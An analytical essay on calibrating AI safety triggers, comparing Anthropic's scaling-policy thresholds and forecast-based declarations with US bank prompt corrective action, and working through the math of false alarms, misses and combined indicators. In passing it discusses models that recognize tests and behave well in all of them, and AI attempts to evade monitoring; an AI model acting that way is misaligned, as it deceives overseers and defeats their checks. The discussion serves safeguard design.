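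By the same reasoning, the threshold for reporting a concern should be well below the threshold for pausing work, because a report takes staff time and may reveal something sensitive, while a pause stops the work. With the cost ratios used earlier for monitoring and halting, a developer should report at a 0.1 percent chance of danger and pause at 9 percent. In the example, a developer using the 0.1 percent threshold would report on 84 percent of the harmless models.

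Anthropic's policy already separates the two to some extent. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analyzed. It doesn't have to decide first whether the model has crossed a threshold, but the analysis prevents harm only if someone acts on it. For misalignment, developers also need stronger evidence under the policy as the risk gets harder to rule out. While sabotage by AI is merely plausible, a simple argument that the models' abilities are limited may be enough.

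### Triggers that fire on forecasts

A forecast gives an even earlier warning than a low threshold. A forecast can trigger Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress, because the threshold covers progress that the company will "observe or expect". If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold increase. To meet the threshold, the trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. A separate condition covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

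Forecasts matter here because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is complete. In an October 26, 2026 securities filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. Zinner reports that a week later it added that this had already happened. Anthropic made its forecast-based declaration eight days after that, on November 10.

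The disagreements that autumn show that observations alone would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

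Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate had risen to about 2 by November, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR measured against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which differs slightly from the baseline in Anthropic's policy. A rule-in standard would not yet have fired, because the low end of the range is below 2, whereas a rule-out standard would have fired months earlier. With the same relative uncertainty, a rule-out standard fires once the central estimate passes about 1.3, and a rule-in standard fires at about 3.

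The rule for choosing a threshold also applies to forecasts. Suppose the data that would confirm a doubling arrive six months late. Extra safeguards cost 1 unit a month, and going without them costs 4 units a month if the forecast is right. Over the six months, acting on a wrong forecast wastes 6 units and ignoring a right one loses 24, so the company should act if the forecast has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. The length of the delay doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies both costs. But if advances in AI research speed up further research, later months without safeguards do more harm than the first. If going without them costs an average of 8 units a month, the threshold falls to about 11 percent.

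A forecast can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth acting on, if the response imposes little burden and the company drops it when the data contradict the forecast. Most of what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold is a fairly small burden compared with a pause. It intends to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, and systematically check its models' behavior. Many of these measures would be useful even if the forecast were wrong.

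The bigger weakness is that "expect" has no date or probability. Someone who expects AI research to double its pace in 2030 already expects it, so on a literal reading the trigger could have fired years ago. A workable trigger would specify, for example, a 20 percent chance of a doubling within the next 12 months. The company could then score its forecasts against what happened, and outsiders could judge whether it tends to be early or late.

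Outsiders can't do this now. Zinner points out that the November filing names no future models and gives neither a size nor a date for the expected acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions included forecasts for future models. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Still, if only the company can see a forecast, it has a great deal of freedom over when its own trigger fires.

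The forecast also does not fit well with the rest of the policy. Some duties begin when a particular model crosses the threshold, such as an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. The November declaration was about the company's overall progress, not a particular model, so it is unclear when those duties start. According to the filing, the company was still evaluating the implications.

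### Developers who revise their own thresholds

AI companies can also change the threshold itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, but nobody outside the company has a veto. The table shows some revisions to Anthropic's thresholds and safeguards.

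| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Drops the sixfold margin | Testing is too immature to support a precise number |
| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs and splits the one for AI research in two | To clarify which abilities call for more than ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders | The threats in question depend little on stolen models |
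| February 2026 | Separates its own plans from recommendations for the industry | One company can't keep the total risk low alone |
| May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the danger it has in mind more closely |
| July 2026 | Excludes steady or slowing progress from the AI research threshold, even if AI is making it much faster than it would otherwise be | A steady pace does not suggest that progress will keep accelerating |

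Some of the changes corrected mistakes rather than weakening the policy. A company that writes a threshold in advance will sometimes describe the wrong thing, as Anthropic decided it had done with its early trigger for models that can copy themselves. But if the company can rewrite a threshold whenever it becomes inconvenient, it keeps the discretion that fixing the rule in advance was supposed to remove.

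The May 2026 revision shows how hard it is to tell whether a change to a threshold corrects it or merely weakens it. The old wording covered models that would significantly help expert-backed teams. The new wording covers only models that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which comes close to the old description but doesn't meet the new one. The new threshold may well be better. Anthropic could show the effect of the change by reporting, for a year or so, how each model would be classified under both wordings.

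The February revision was the most far-reaching, because it removed the commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic gave three reasons: the ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that no company could achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Semafor reports that competition was also part of the reasoning, and that one executive doubted unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

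These reasons fit the cost formula. When escalation meant adding classifiers, Anthropic could accept the false alarms that a rule-out standard produces. At the higher levels, the same standard could have required it to stop altogether on inconclusive evidence while less careful rivals continued, so the cost of a false alarm was far greater. This argument is weakened by the fact that Anthropic estimates the cost itself and has a commercial interest in a high figure. It kept a narrower promise to delay. If it develops a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will hold back development as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

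Version 3 also left out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber operations as an ability under investigation, for which the company had not yet decided on a threshold, and the current table of thresholds has no entry for them. Neither the announcement of version 3 nor the policy's changelog gives a reason for the omission. Anthropic says generally that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, which it describes as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. By that definition, it might consider even very costly cyberattacks too small to include.

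Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for leaving cyberattacks out of its core threat models. The omission did not remove any trigger, because the old cyber category never had a threshold. Anthropic also still tests its models' cyber abilities and restricts access to the strongest models. But its policy had no cyber threshold in the same year that OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its own.

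## How bank ladders fixed their thresholds and what followed

Unlike an AI company, a US bank can't rewrite or drop its thresholds. Congress created the prompt corrective action (PCA) ladder in 1991, after supervisors had let insolvent savings institutions stay open through the 1980s while the cost of closing them grew. Lawmakers wanted to prevent forbearance, a supervisor's failure to act on a problem it knows about. PCA was in force during a later crisis in which about 300 banks failed, so it has a record that AI triggers lack.

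### The five categories

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, federal supervisors sort banks into five categories by their capital. The table shows the current thresholds for nationally chartered banks from the eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), which the supervisors have amended several times. Total capital is the broadest measure. Tier 1 capital is narrower and consists mainly of shareholders' equity, and common equity is narrower still. The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, while the leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by unweighted total assets.

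| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | under 8% | under 6% | under 4.5% | under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | under 6% | under 4% | under 3% | under 3% |

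The fifth category, critically undercapitalized, has its own measure. A bank enters it when its tangible equity, which is Tier 1 capital plus some preferred stock, falls to 2 percent or less of total assets.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists the earlier thresholds. Since then, regulators have added the common equity ratio and raised the three Tier 1 thresholds from 6, 4 and 3 percent to 8, 6 and 4 percent. The thresholds for total capital, the leverage ratio and tangible equity are the same as in 1992.

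Each of the three lowest categories brings harsher measures:

- **Undercapitalized:** The bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital, generally within 45 days. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank generally can't grow, buy other companies, open branches or enter new lines of business.
- **Significantly undercapitalized:** The supervisor must also take at least one step from a list that includes making the bank sell shares, merge, pay less interest on deposits or dismiss managers. Senior executives can't receive bonuses or raises without approval.
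- **Critically undercapitalized:** Within 90 days, the supervisor must put the bank under the control of a receiver or conservator, or document why some other action would work better.

The last rule has exceptions. The supervisor can choose another action if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees, and can renew that choice every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the supervisor must appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent and improving and the heads of both agencies state in writing that they do not expect it to fail.

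A bank that falls short on any one ratio moves down the ladder. In GAO's example, a fast-growing bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital is undercapitalized because its leverage ratio is 3.5 percent. The ratios all measure capital, and a second one adds little information to the first. GAO found that, among banks that later failed, a simple ratio of equity to assets had a correlation of 0.99 with the leverage ratio and 0.97 with the Tier 1 ratio.

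Supervisors can also choose to treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of unsafe practices or an uncorrected poor rating for its loans, management, earnings or access to cash. They can't use this power to put a bank in the lowest category.

### Where the numbers came from

The statute gives supervisors a narrow range for the lowest threshold and lets them set the others. The threshold for critical undercapitalization must be at least 2 percent of total assets and generally no more than 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio. That minimum was 4 percent, so supervisors could choose anything from 2 to 2.6 percent, and they chose 2. For the line between adequately capitalized and undercapitalized, they used the minimum capital requirements that banks already had to meet by the end of 1992. Two of these, 8 percent for total capital and 4 percent for Tier 1, came from the international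 Basel agreement of 1988.

The FDIC (1992) gave no reasons for its thresholds when it adopted its rule in September 1992. It estimated that about 98 percent of the 12,000 insured banks and 90 percent of the 2,000 insured savings institutions already had enough capital for the top two categories. This probably made the thresholds easier to adopt, but it doesn't show that they were set at the right levels.

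Neither the statute nor the FDIC's announcement compares the cost of restricting a sound bank with the cost of missing a weak one. The statute's stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term loss to the insurance fund. That goal covers the fund's losses when supervisors act too late, but not what a false alarm costs a sound bank's owners and borrowers, so a supervisor who followed it literally would set the thresholds too high.

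Officials knew roughly how many banks the rule would affect. According to American Banker's *Fed votes capital-adequacy rule*, the rule would lead to the seizure of about 50 banks and restrict 200 others. Federal Reserve vice chairman David Mullins defended it, saying, "We need to increase our intolerance of undercapitalized institutions."

The original law also required supervisors to set numerical early-warning thresholds for banks' loan quality and earnings, so that they would act before capital fell. Congress removed this requirement in 1994. The agencies instead proposed guidelines on monitoring, reporting and corrective action, according to a notice from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Regulators also tried to add a measure of how concentrated a bank's loans were, but couldn't find a reliable enough one.

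For years, none of this seemed to matter. By late 1993, fewer than 1 percent of banks were in the three lowest categories, and American Banker ran an article headlined *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant*. Annual bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007.

### PCA's record in the financial crisis

GAO studied what happened from January 2006 through September 2010. The following table counts a bank's fall into any of the three lowest categories as an alarm, and its failure as the danger. The last figure is an estimate based on the roughly 8,600 banks that supervisors rated at the start of 2006.

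| | Bank failed | Bank did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entered PCA | 270 | 299 |
| Did not enter PCA | 25 | about 8,000 |

The hit rate is 270 out of 295, or 92 percent. If all 299 survivors count as false alarms, the false-alarm rate is 3.6 percent, and 47 percent of alarms preceded a failure. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.2, better than most medical tests achieve. By the formula for the best threshold, this trigger would be right if a miss were about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, although nobody seems to have chosen that ratio.

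These figures make PCA look far better than it was, because they ignore when the alarm came. In nearly half of the failures, the bank had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Counting only alarms that came more than two quarters before failure lowers the hit rate to roughly 50 percent. Capital is what remains after a bank absorbs its losses, so a bank that has almost run out of it is already close to failing. An indicator can therefore have a very high d′ even if it detects danger only shortly before it arrives.

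All 270 banks that failed after entering PCA caused losses to the insurance fund, although PCA's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without entering PCA. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that PCA reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

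Many banks also skipped rungs. Of the 270, 69 entered PCA as significantly undercapitalized and 39 as critically undercapitalized, so 40 percent missed the first rung's milder measures. A ladder can escalate gradually only if the indicator changes slowly relative to how often it is checked. Banks report their capital every quarter, which was not often enough in 2008.

### Why the survivors are not all false alarms

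The 299 survivors had different outcomes:

| Condition in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, often through a merger | 46 |
| Open and no longer in either group | 30 |

Most of the 223 were still in danger when the study ended, and some may have failed later. The 46 that dissolved cheaply are arguably PCA's best results, since the law's purpose was to end banks' problems at low cost. The remaining 30 clearly recovered, but even they may have done so because PCA made them raise capital or stop growing, in which case the alarms were correct and the response worked.

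So the share of alarms that were false could be anywhere from zero to 53 percent, depending on what would have happened without PCA. The same problem affects any trigger that leads to an effective response, because an averted danger looks like a false alarm afterward. To tell the two apart, supervisors would need to compare these banks with similar ones they had left alone.

Counting alarms also misses one of PCA's benefits. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, so PCA can make banks safer even if its restrictions are never triggered. They also said the 90-day rule gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. An industry group complained that PCA makes downturns worse because it forces banks to keep their capital when they most need to use it.

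### Indicators that gave earlier warning

GAO also looked for indicators that would have worked sooner. The table compares capital with the share of total assets made up of nonperforming loans, which are mainly loans whose borrowers have fallen behind on payments.

| First quarter of | Leverage ratio, banks that later failed | Nonperforming loans, banks that later failed | Nonperforming loans, healthy peers |
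|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2007 | 11.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2008 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 2009 | 5.5% | 10.1% | 2.7% |

In early 2008, the banks that would later fail still had a combined leverage ratio far above the 5 percent needed to be well capitalized. But their share of nonperforming loans was already more than three times that of their peers.

GAO then built a statistical model with five indicators that researchers had identified in the 1990s: capital, earnings, nonperforming loans, easily sold securities and reliance on unstable funding. It later added a measure of how concentrated a bank's loans were. For an average bank in the model, a rise of one standard deviation in nonperforming loans increased the chance of failure within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. A rise of one standard deviation in loan concentration increased it to 3.7 percent.

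Capital still predicted failures over the next year but was much less useful over two years. In the five-indicator model, its coefficient fell by more than three-quarters at the two-year horizon, while the coefficient for nonperforming loans rose by half. Regulators can therefore reasonably use capital to decide when to close a bank, but it is a poor guide to when they should start repairing one.

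The model also assigned higher risk to the banks that PCA missed. In early 2008, banks that would later fail without entering PCA had an average estimated failure risk of about 20 percent, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. The gap is more informative than the percentages because GAO chose two peers for each failed bank, which made failures far more common in its sample than among banks generally. GAO also estimated and tested the model on the same data, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is, although the five indicators were chosen based on earlier crises.

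Supervisors often knew about the problems, so better indicators would not have been enough. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing. The median bank failed 631 days after joining the list. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action outside PCA until their last 180 days. That share later fell to about 22 percent as supervisors acted faster.

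GAO recommended that regulators consider higher capital thresholds, thresholds that depend on a bank's risks, and additional triggers tied to unsafe practices. It said that the right threshold depends on the relative costs of unnecessary intervention and missed failures, but it didn't estimate either cost. Most of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted to change prompt corrective action, and none ranked leaving it alone among their top three options. The FDIC warned that triggers based on anything other than capital seemed more likely to have unintended consequences. Regulators set up a working group, which decided not to ask Congress for such triggers.

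### The 2023 failures

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 without any warning from PCA. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that SVB's parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for similar banks. Signature's ratio was 10 percent. PCA requires only 6.5 percent for its top category.

Other signs were clear. From 2019 to 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, while the median for 19 similar banks was 33 percent. Both relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. SVB had also bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose.

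Supervisors had raised concerns about both banks since 2018. SVB had three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its supervisory program, but the Federal Reserve didn't begin an informal enforcement action until July 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank failed. Some of the FDIC's recommendations about Signature's access to cash dated from 2018 and were still unresolved in 2023. The FDIC took its first enforcement action against Signature the day before the bank closed.

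The cost of these misses depends on how one counts it. Early estimates put the loss to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion, while GAO's follow-up report from November 2024, also called *Bank Supervision* (2024), gives a net loss of $3.2 billion. Neither figure includes the wider harm to the economy. Experts can't easily put a cost on two past bank failures, so nobody should expect a precise cost ratio for AI catastrophes.

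In March 2024, GAO again asked for triggers that don't depend on capital, this time in a request to Congress. It made a strong case that PCA's indicator was incomplete, but a weaker one for any particular replacement. Rapid growth and unstable deposits stand out now because these two banks failed, and GAO did not report how many sound banks would have set off the same triggers. FDIC officials thought such triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the recent failures and would cost little to introduce. They also noted that indicators relevant to past crises may not be relevant to future ones.

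In August 2023 the FDIC adopted a rule that requires its examiners to consider stronger action when a serious concern is still unresolved at the end of an examination cycle. The rule would have applied to Signature as early as 2019. But banks often take a long time to fix problems, so a trigger like this can raise many false alarms. The Federal Reserve issued 6,866 concerns between January 2018 and May 2023, and GAO estimated that 72 percent of such concerns closed within two years. At that rate, a trigger for any concern open longer than two years would eventually fire on about 1,900 of them, and very few of the banks involved would be about to fail. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the response is a review by senior staff, but not if it is a ban on growth.

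Little has changed since. GAO reported that Congress had not acted on its recommendation by February 2026. The Federal Reserve changed how it combines large banks' ratings in 2025, but it told GAO in August 2026 that it was still evaluating its procedures for escalating concerns. It has also never finalized the early intervention rule it proposed in 2012, although a 2010 law requires one.

### How a crude trigger can beat a better-informed supervisor

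GAO's findings seem to support giving supervisors more information and more freedom to use it. Evanoff and Wall (2003), in *Subordinated Debt and Prompt Corrective Regulatory Action*, explain why a fixed trigger can still be useful. In their model, T1 is the cost of disciplining a sound bank and T2 is the cost of failing to discipline a weak one, so the cost ratio is T2/T1.

Suppose first that supervisors always act in the public interest. An examination shows that a bank is sound, shows that it is weak, or leaves the examiner uncertain. If an uncertain bank has a probability q of being sound, the examiner should discipline it when

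q × T1 < (1 − q) × T2

As before, the rule is to act when the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + cost ratio). A second indicator, such as a capital ratio, can help when an examiner is unsure about a bank. Using it for every bank would be wasteful, because it would sometimes override an examiner who already knows whether the bank is in danger.

Now suppose that examiners always know which banks are weak, but that supervisors exercise forbearance on a share λ of them and report those banks as sound. A fixed trigger will restrict some sound banks by mistake, but it will also catch some of the weak ones that supervisors would have let go. Restricting a weak bank helps only if the supervisor wouldn't have acted anyway, so the expected benefit is λ × T2. The trigger should therefore fire when

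probability that the bank is weak > 1 / (1 + λ × cost ratio)

More forbearance makes the right side smaller, so the trigger should fire on less evidence. For a capital ratio, where low values are dangerous, this means a higher threshold. Evanoff and Wall's statement that forbearance lowers the threshold appears to be a slip, because their derivative is positive and they conclude that more banks should face discipline, which requires a higher threshold. Their formula for the best threshold also has a sign error, and correcting it gives the rule above.

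The table shows the size of the effect for 1,000 banks, 50 of them weak, when a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm and the indicator has a d′ of 2. A higher score means more danger, so a lower threshold is stricter. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Share of weak banks that supervisors let go | Best threshold | Cost with supervisors alone | Cost with supervisors and the trigger |
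|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.13 | 100 | 71 |
| 50% | 1.32 | 500 | 213 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1,000 | 309 |

The trigger alone would cost 309 units, which is less than perfectly informed supervisors would cost if they ignored more than about 31 percent of weak banks. Combining the two would cost even less, because the trigger would have to catch only the weak banks that supervisors ignore.

The model partly justifies PCA's late alarms, because a trigger that fires late is a sensible backstop if supervisors usually act early. But GAO found that supervisors often failed to act early, and the model implies that with so much forbearance, thresholds should be stricter than PCA's were.

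PCA's indicator is also easier to influence than the model assumes. A bank's reported capital falls only when the bank recognizes its losses or its supervisor makes it do so. A supervisor who wants to be lenient can accept the bank's optimistic accounts. Evanoff and Wall cite US banks' loans to Latin America in the 1980s and Japanese banks' bad loans in the late 1990s as examples. They therefore propose adding an indicator that supervisors don't control: the extra interest that investors demand on a bank's subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts.

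In their data, this indicator predicted poor supervisory ratings better than PCA's capital categories did. With a threshold of 0.84 percentage points above the interest on US government debt, it caught 10 of the 13 cases with poor ratings, but it also flagged 183 cases with satisfactory ones.

Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the supervisors could have been wrong or lenient. Evanoff and Wall excluded smaller banks, whose debt trades too rarely to give a reliable price. In about 60 percent of the remaining cases they found another sign of trouble, such as an unusually early re-examination, and in 39 cases they found none. They checked several signs, so some matches may be due to chance. Market prices can also move for reasons unrelated to a bank's health. Many of the alarms came after the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998,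 when investors wanted more interest on many kinds of debt. Excluding that period lowers the share of cases with no other sign of trouble from 40 to 23 percent.

### Thresholds chosen by weighing the errors

Economists who try to predict national banking crises have been more explicit about false alarms and misses than the designers of PCA. In *The Twin Crises* (1999), Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart studied 26 banking crises and 76 currency crises in 20 countries. For each indicator, they chose the threshold with the lowest ratio of false-alarm rate to hit rate.

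This ratio accounts for both errors but not their costs, and it tends to favor very high thresholds. In the earlier AI example with a d′ of 2, the ratio is 0.45 at a threshold of 0.17, 0.12 at 1.32 and 0.02 at 2.47. It keeps improving as the threshold rises, even though the trigger at 2.47 misses two-thirds of the dangerous models.

Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken added the missing preference in a 2011 paper on costly booms and busts in asset prices. They chose the threshold that minimizes

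loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, shows how much the policymaker minds missing a crisis. They then compared the result with the loss from ignoring the indicator and either always or never sounding the alarm. An indicator that can't beat the better of those two is useless to that policymaker.

It is easy to misread θ as a statement about costs alone. Because the formula weighs rates and not numbers of errors, θ also includes the base rate:

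θ / (1 − θ) = odds of danger × cost ratio

If 5 percent of cases are dangerous, setting θ to 0.5 means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even though 0.5 looks neutral. A policymaker who thinks the two errors are equally bad should set θ to 0.05.

Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius argued in 2014 that policymakers usually can't quantify these costs. They compared indicators by the area under the ROC curve, which summarizes performance at every threshold. This can identify the better indicator, but someone still has to choose its threshold. They also required warnings to come at least a year and a half before a crisis, because policies take time to work. PCA would do badly by that standard, despite its 92 percent hit rate.

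### What carries over to AI

The argument about forbearance also applies well to AI, because it doesn't depend on banking data. An AI company's staff may know more about a model than any fixed test can measure, but they also have commercial reasons to delay a restriction. If they would ignore a large enough share of real dangers, a cruder trigger would do better than their judgment, provided it is hard for them to influence. Banks can delay recognizing losses, and AI companies have even more freedom, because they often choose the tests, run them and interpret the results. Giving at least one of these jobs to an outsider would make the trigger a better safeguard against forbearance.

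AI triggers can also fire too late. An incident trigger, like a capital ratio, fires after some of the harm has happened. Each AI trigger should therefore come with an estimate of how long its response takes, and an alarm that leaves less time than that should count as a miss. Developers should also expect models to skip rungs, as 40 percent of the failed banks in PCA did. A new model can be much more capable than the last one, so testing it only for the next rung is risky.

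This method of calibration does not work for AI triggers. GAO's data on 295 failures give PCA's hit rate to within about 3 percentage points. If a trigger had caught all of only three AI catastrophes, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37 percent. The banking record could accumulate because deposit insurance and mergers limit the damage from most bank failures, but nobody should want a similar record of AI catastrophes.

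One way around this is to calibrate triggers on milder events. One of the early-warning models that Evanoff and Wall use predicts poor supervisory ratings instead of failures, because poor ratings are much more common. AI developers could similarly check whether their indicators predict break-ins by AI agents or attempts to evade monitoring. This works only if the milder events have the same causes as the catastrophes. A poor rating is often a stage on the way to a bank's failure, but the connection is less certain for AI, especially for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm.

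A period without bank failures is also weak evidence that the thresholds are right. No banks failed between June 2004 and January 2007, so PCA's thresholds would have looked adequate then, but 157 banks failed in 2010.

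## One strike or several: combining indicators

Most triggers use more than one indicator, so someone has to decide how many must look bad before the response begins. Under a one-strike rule, any single indicator past its threshold is enough, as when one low capital ratio puts a bank in a lower PCA category. A composite rule escalates on a count or weighted score of the indicators. The right choice depends partly on the relative costs of false alarms and misses, but more on whether the indicators measure the same danger and whether they tend to be wrong at the same time.

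### Counting alarms

Suppose an AI company has three indicators of one danger, each with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Suppose also that the indicators are independent both among dangerous models and among harmless ones, so that within either group, an alarm on one indicator makes an alarm on another no more likely.

Under a one-strike rule, a model goes unrestricted only if none of the three indicators is triggered. The probability of this is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, for a dangerous model and 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, for a harmless one. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous.

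| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses (of 50 dangerous) | False alarms (of 950 harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.4 | 257 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 27 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 24.4 | 1 |

Requiring two of three indicators produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than using one indicator alone, so it is better whatever the costs. Acting on one strike instead of two of three prevents 4.8 misses but adds 231 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 48 times as much as a false alarm. Requiring all three is best only if a miss costs less than about 1.3 times as much as a false alarm.

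One-strike rules get worse as the company adds indicators. With ten, the rule fires on 65 percent of harmless models, and going from three indicators to ten raises the hit rate by less than one percentage point. Requiring four alarms out of ten gives a hit rate of 99.9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent. Four is the best threshold for any cost ratio between about 39 and 1,400. Even someone very worried about misses should therefore want more than one alarm from a set this large, provided the indicators are independent.

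### Weighing the alarms

Likelihood ratios explain these results. An alarm from one of the indicators is 80/10, or 8, times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. The ratio for a silence is 20/90, or about 0.22. If the indicators are independent, the ratios multiply, so one alarm and two silences have a combined ratio of 8 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.4. This pattern lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 5 to 2 percent, but a one-strike rule still restricts the model. The restriction is justified when the cost ratio is above 48.

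Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the best rule for independent indicators with hit rates h and false-alarm rates f:

score = sum of log(h / f) over the alarms + sum of log((1 − h) / (1 − f)) over the silences

The trigger fires when the score exceeds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the single-threshold formula requires. By Neyman and Pearson's result, any rule based on the same alarms that has a higher hit rate also has a higher false-alarm rate. Z. Chair and P. K. Varshney derived this form of the rule in 1986 for networks of sensors that report only whether or not they have raised an alarm.

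The rule reduces to counting when all the indicators are equally good, but counting can give badly wrong results when they differ. Suppose a company has one careful expert assessment and two quick tests. With base-2 logarithms, the weights are in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds of danger.

| Indicator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Weight of an alarm | Weight of a silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
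| Expert assessment | 95% | 1% | +6.6 bits | −4.3 bits |
| Each quick test | 60% | 20% | +1.6 bits | −1.0 bit |

A two-of-three rule has a hit rate of 82 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4.3 percent, so the company would do better to follow the expert assessment alone. The weighted rule does this when the cost ratio is 10. Once the ratio passes about 42, the weighted rule also fires when both quick tests raise an alarm and the assessment doesn't, which increases the hit rate to 96.8 percent and the false-alarm rate to 5 percent.

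The company loses information when it turns a score into an alarm, because a model barely past a threshold then counts the same as one far beyond it. If the three equal indicators in the first example have bell-curve scores, each has a d′ of 2.12, and adding the scores before setting a threshold raises d′ by a factor of √3, to 3.68. At a false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent, adding the scores catches 96 percent of dangerous models, and the two-of-three rule catches 90 percent. A one-strike rule with thresholds strict enough to give the same false-alarm rate catches only 80 percent.

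All of this requires knowing each indicator's hit and false-alarm rates, which AI developers seldom measure. Without those rates, equal weights are reasonable if the indicators are of roughly similar quality, but work poorly if one is much better than the rest. Developers usually have some idea whether one indicator is that much better.

### Indicators that fail together

AI indicators are probably not independent. A model that recognizes tests may behave well in all of them. If testers give a model poor tools, all its scores drop at once.

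Suppose 10 percent of dangerous models evade all three of the original indicators, and each indicator catches 89 percent of the remaining dangerous models. Each indicator's hit rate is still 80 percent, so a company that checked them one at a time would not notice the problem. But the one-strike rule's hit rate falls from 99.2 to 89.9 percent, while the two-of-three rule's falls only from 89.6 to 86.9 percent. The one-strike rule loses more because its advantage comes from cases in which one indicator catches what the others miss. If the false alarms remain independent, the one-strike rule now beats the two-of-three rule only when the cost ratio is above about 156, instead of 48.

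For n equally good scores that the company adds together, with a correlation of ρ between each pair among models of the same kind, the combined discriminability is

d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of 0.5, three indicators have a combined d′ of 2.6, instead of the 3.7 they would have if they were independent. Each additional correlated indicator helps less, and the combined d′ can't exceed 3.0, so even a hundred of them are worse than three independent ones.

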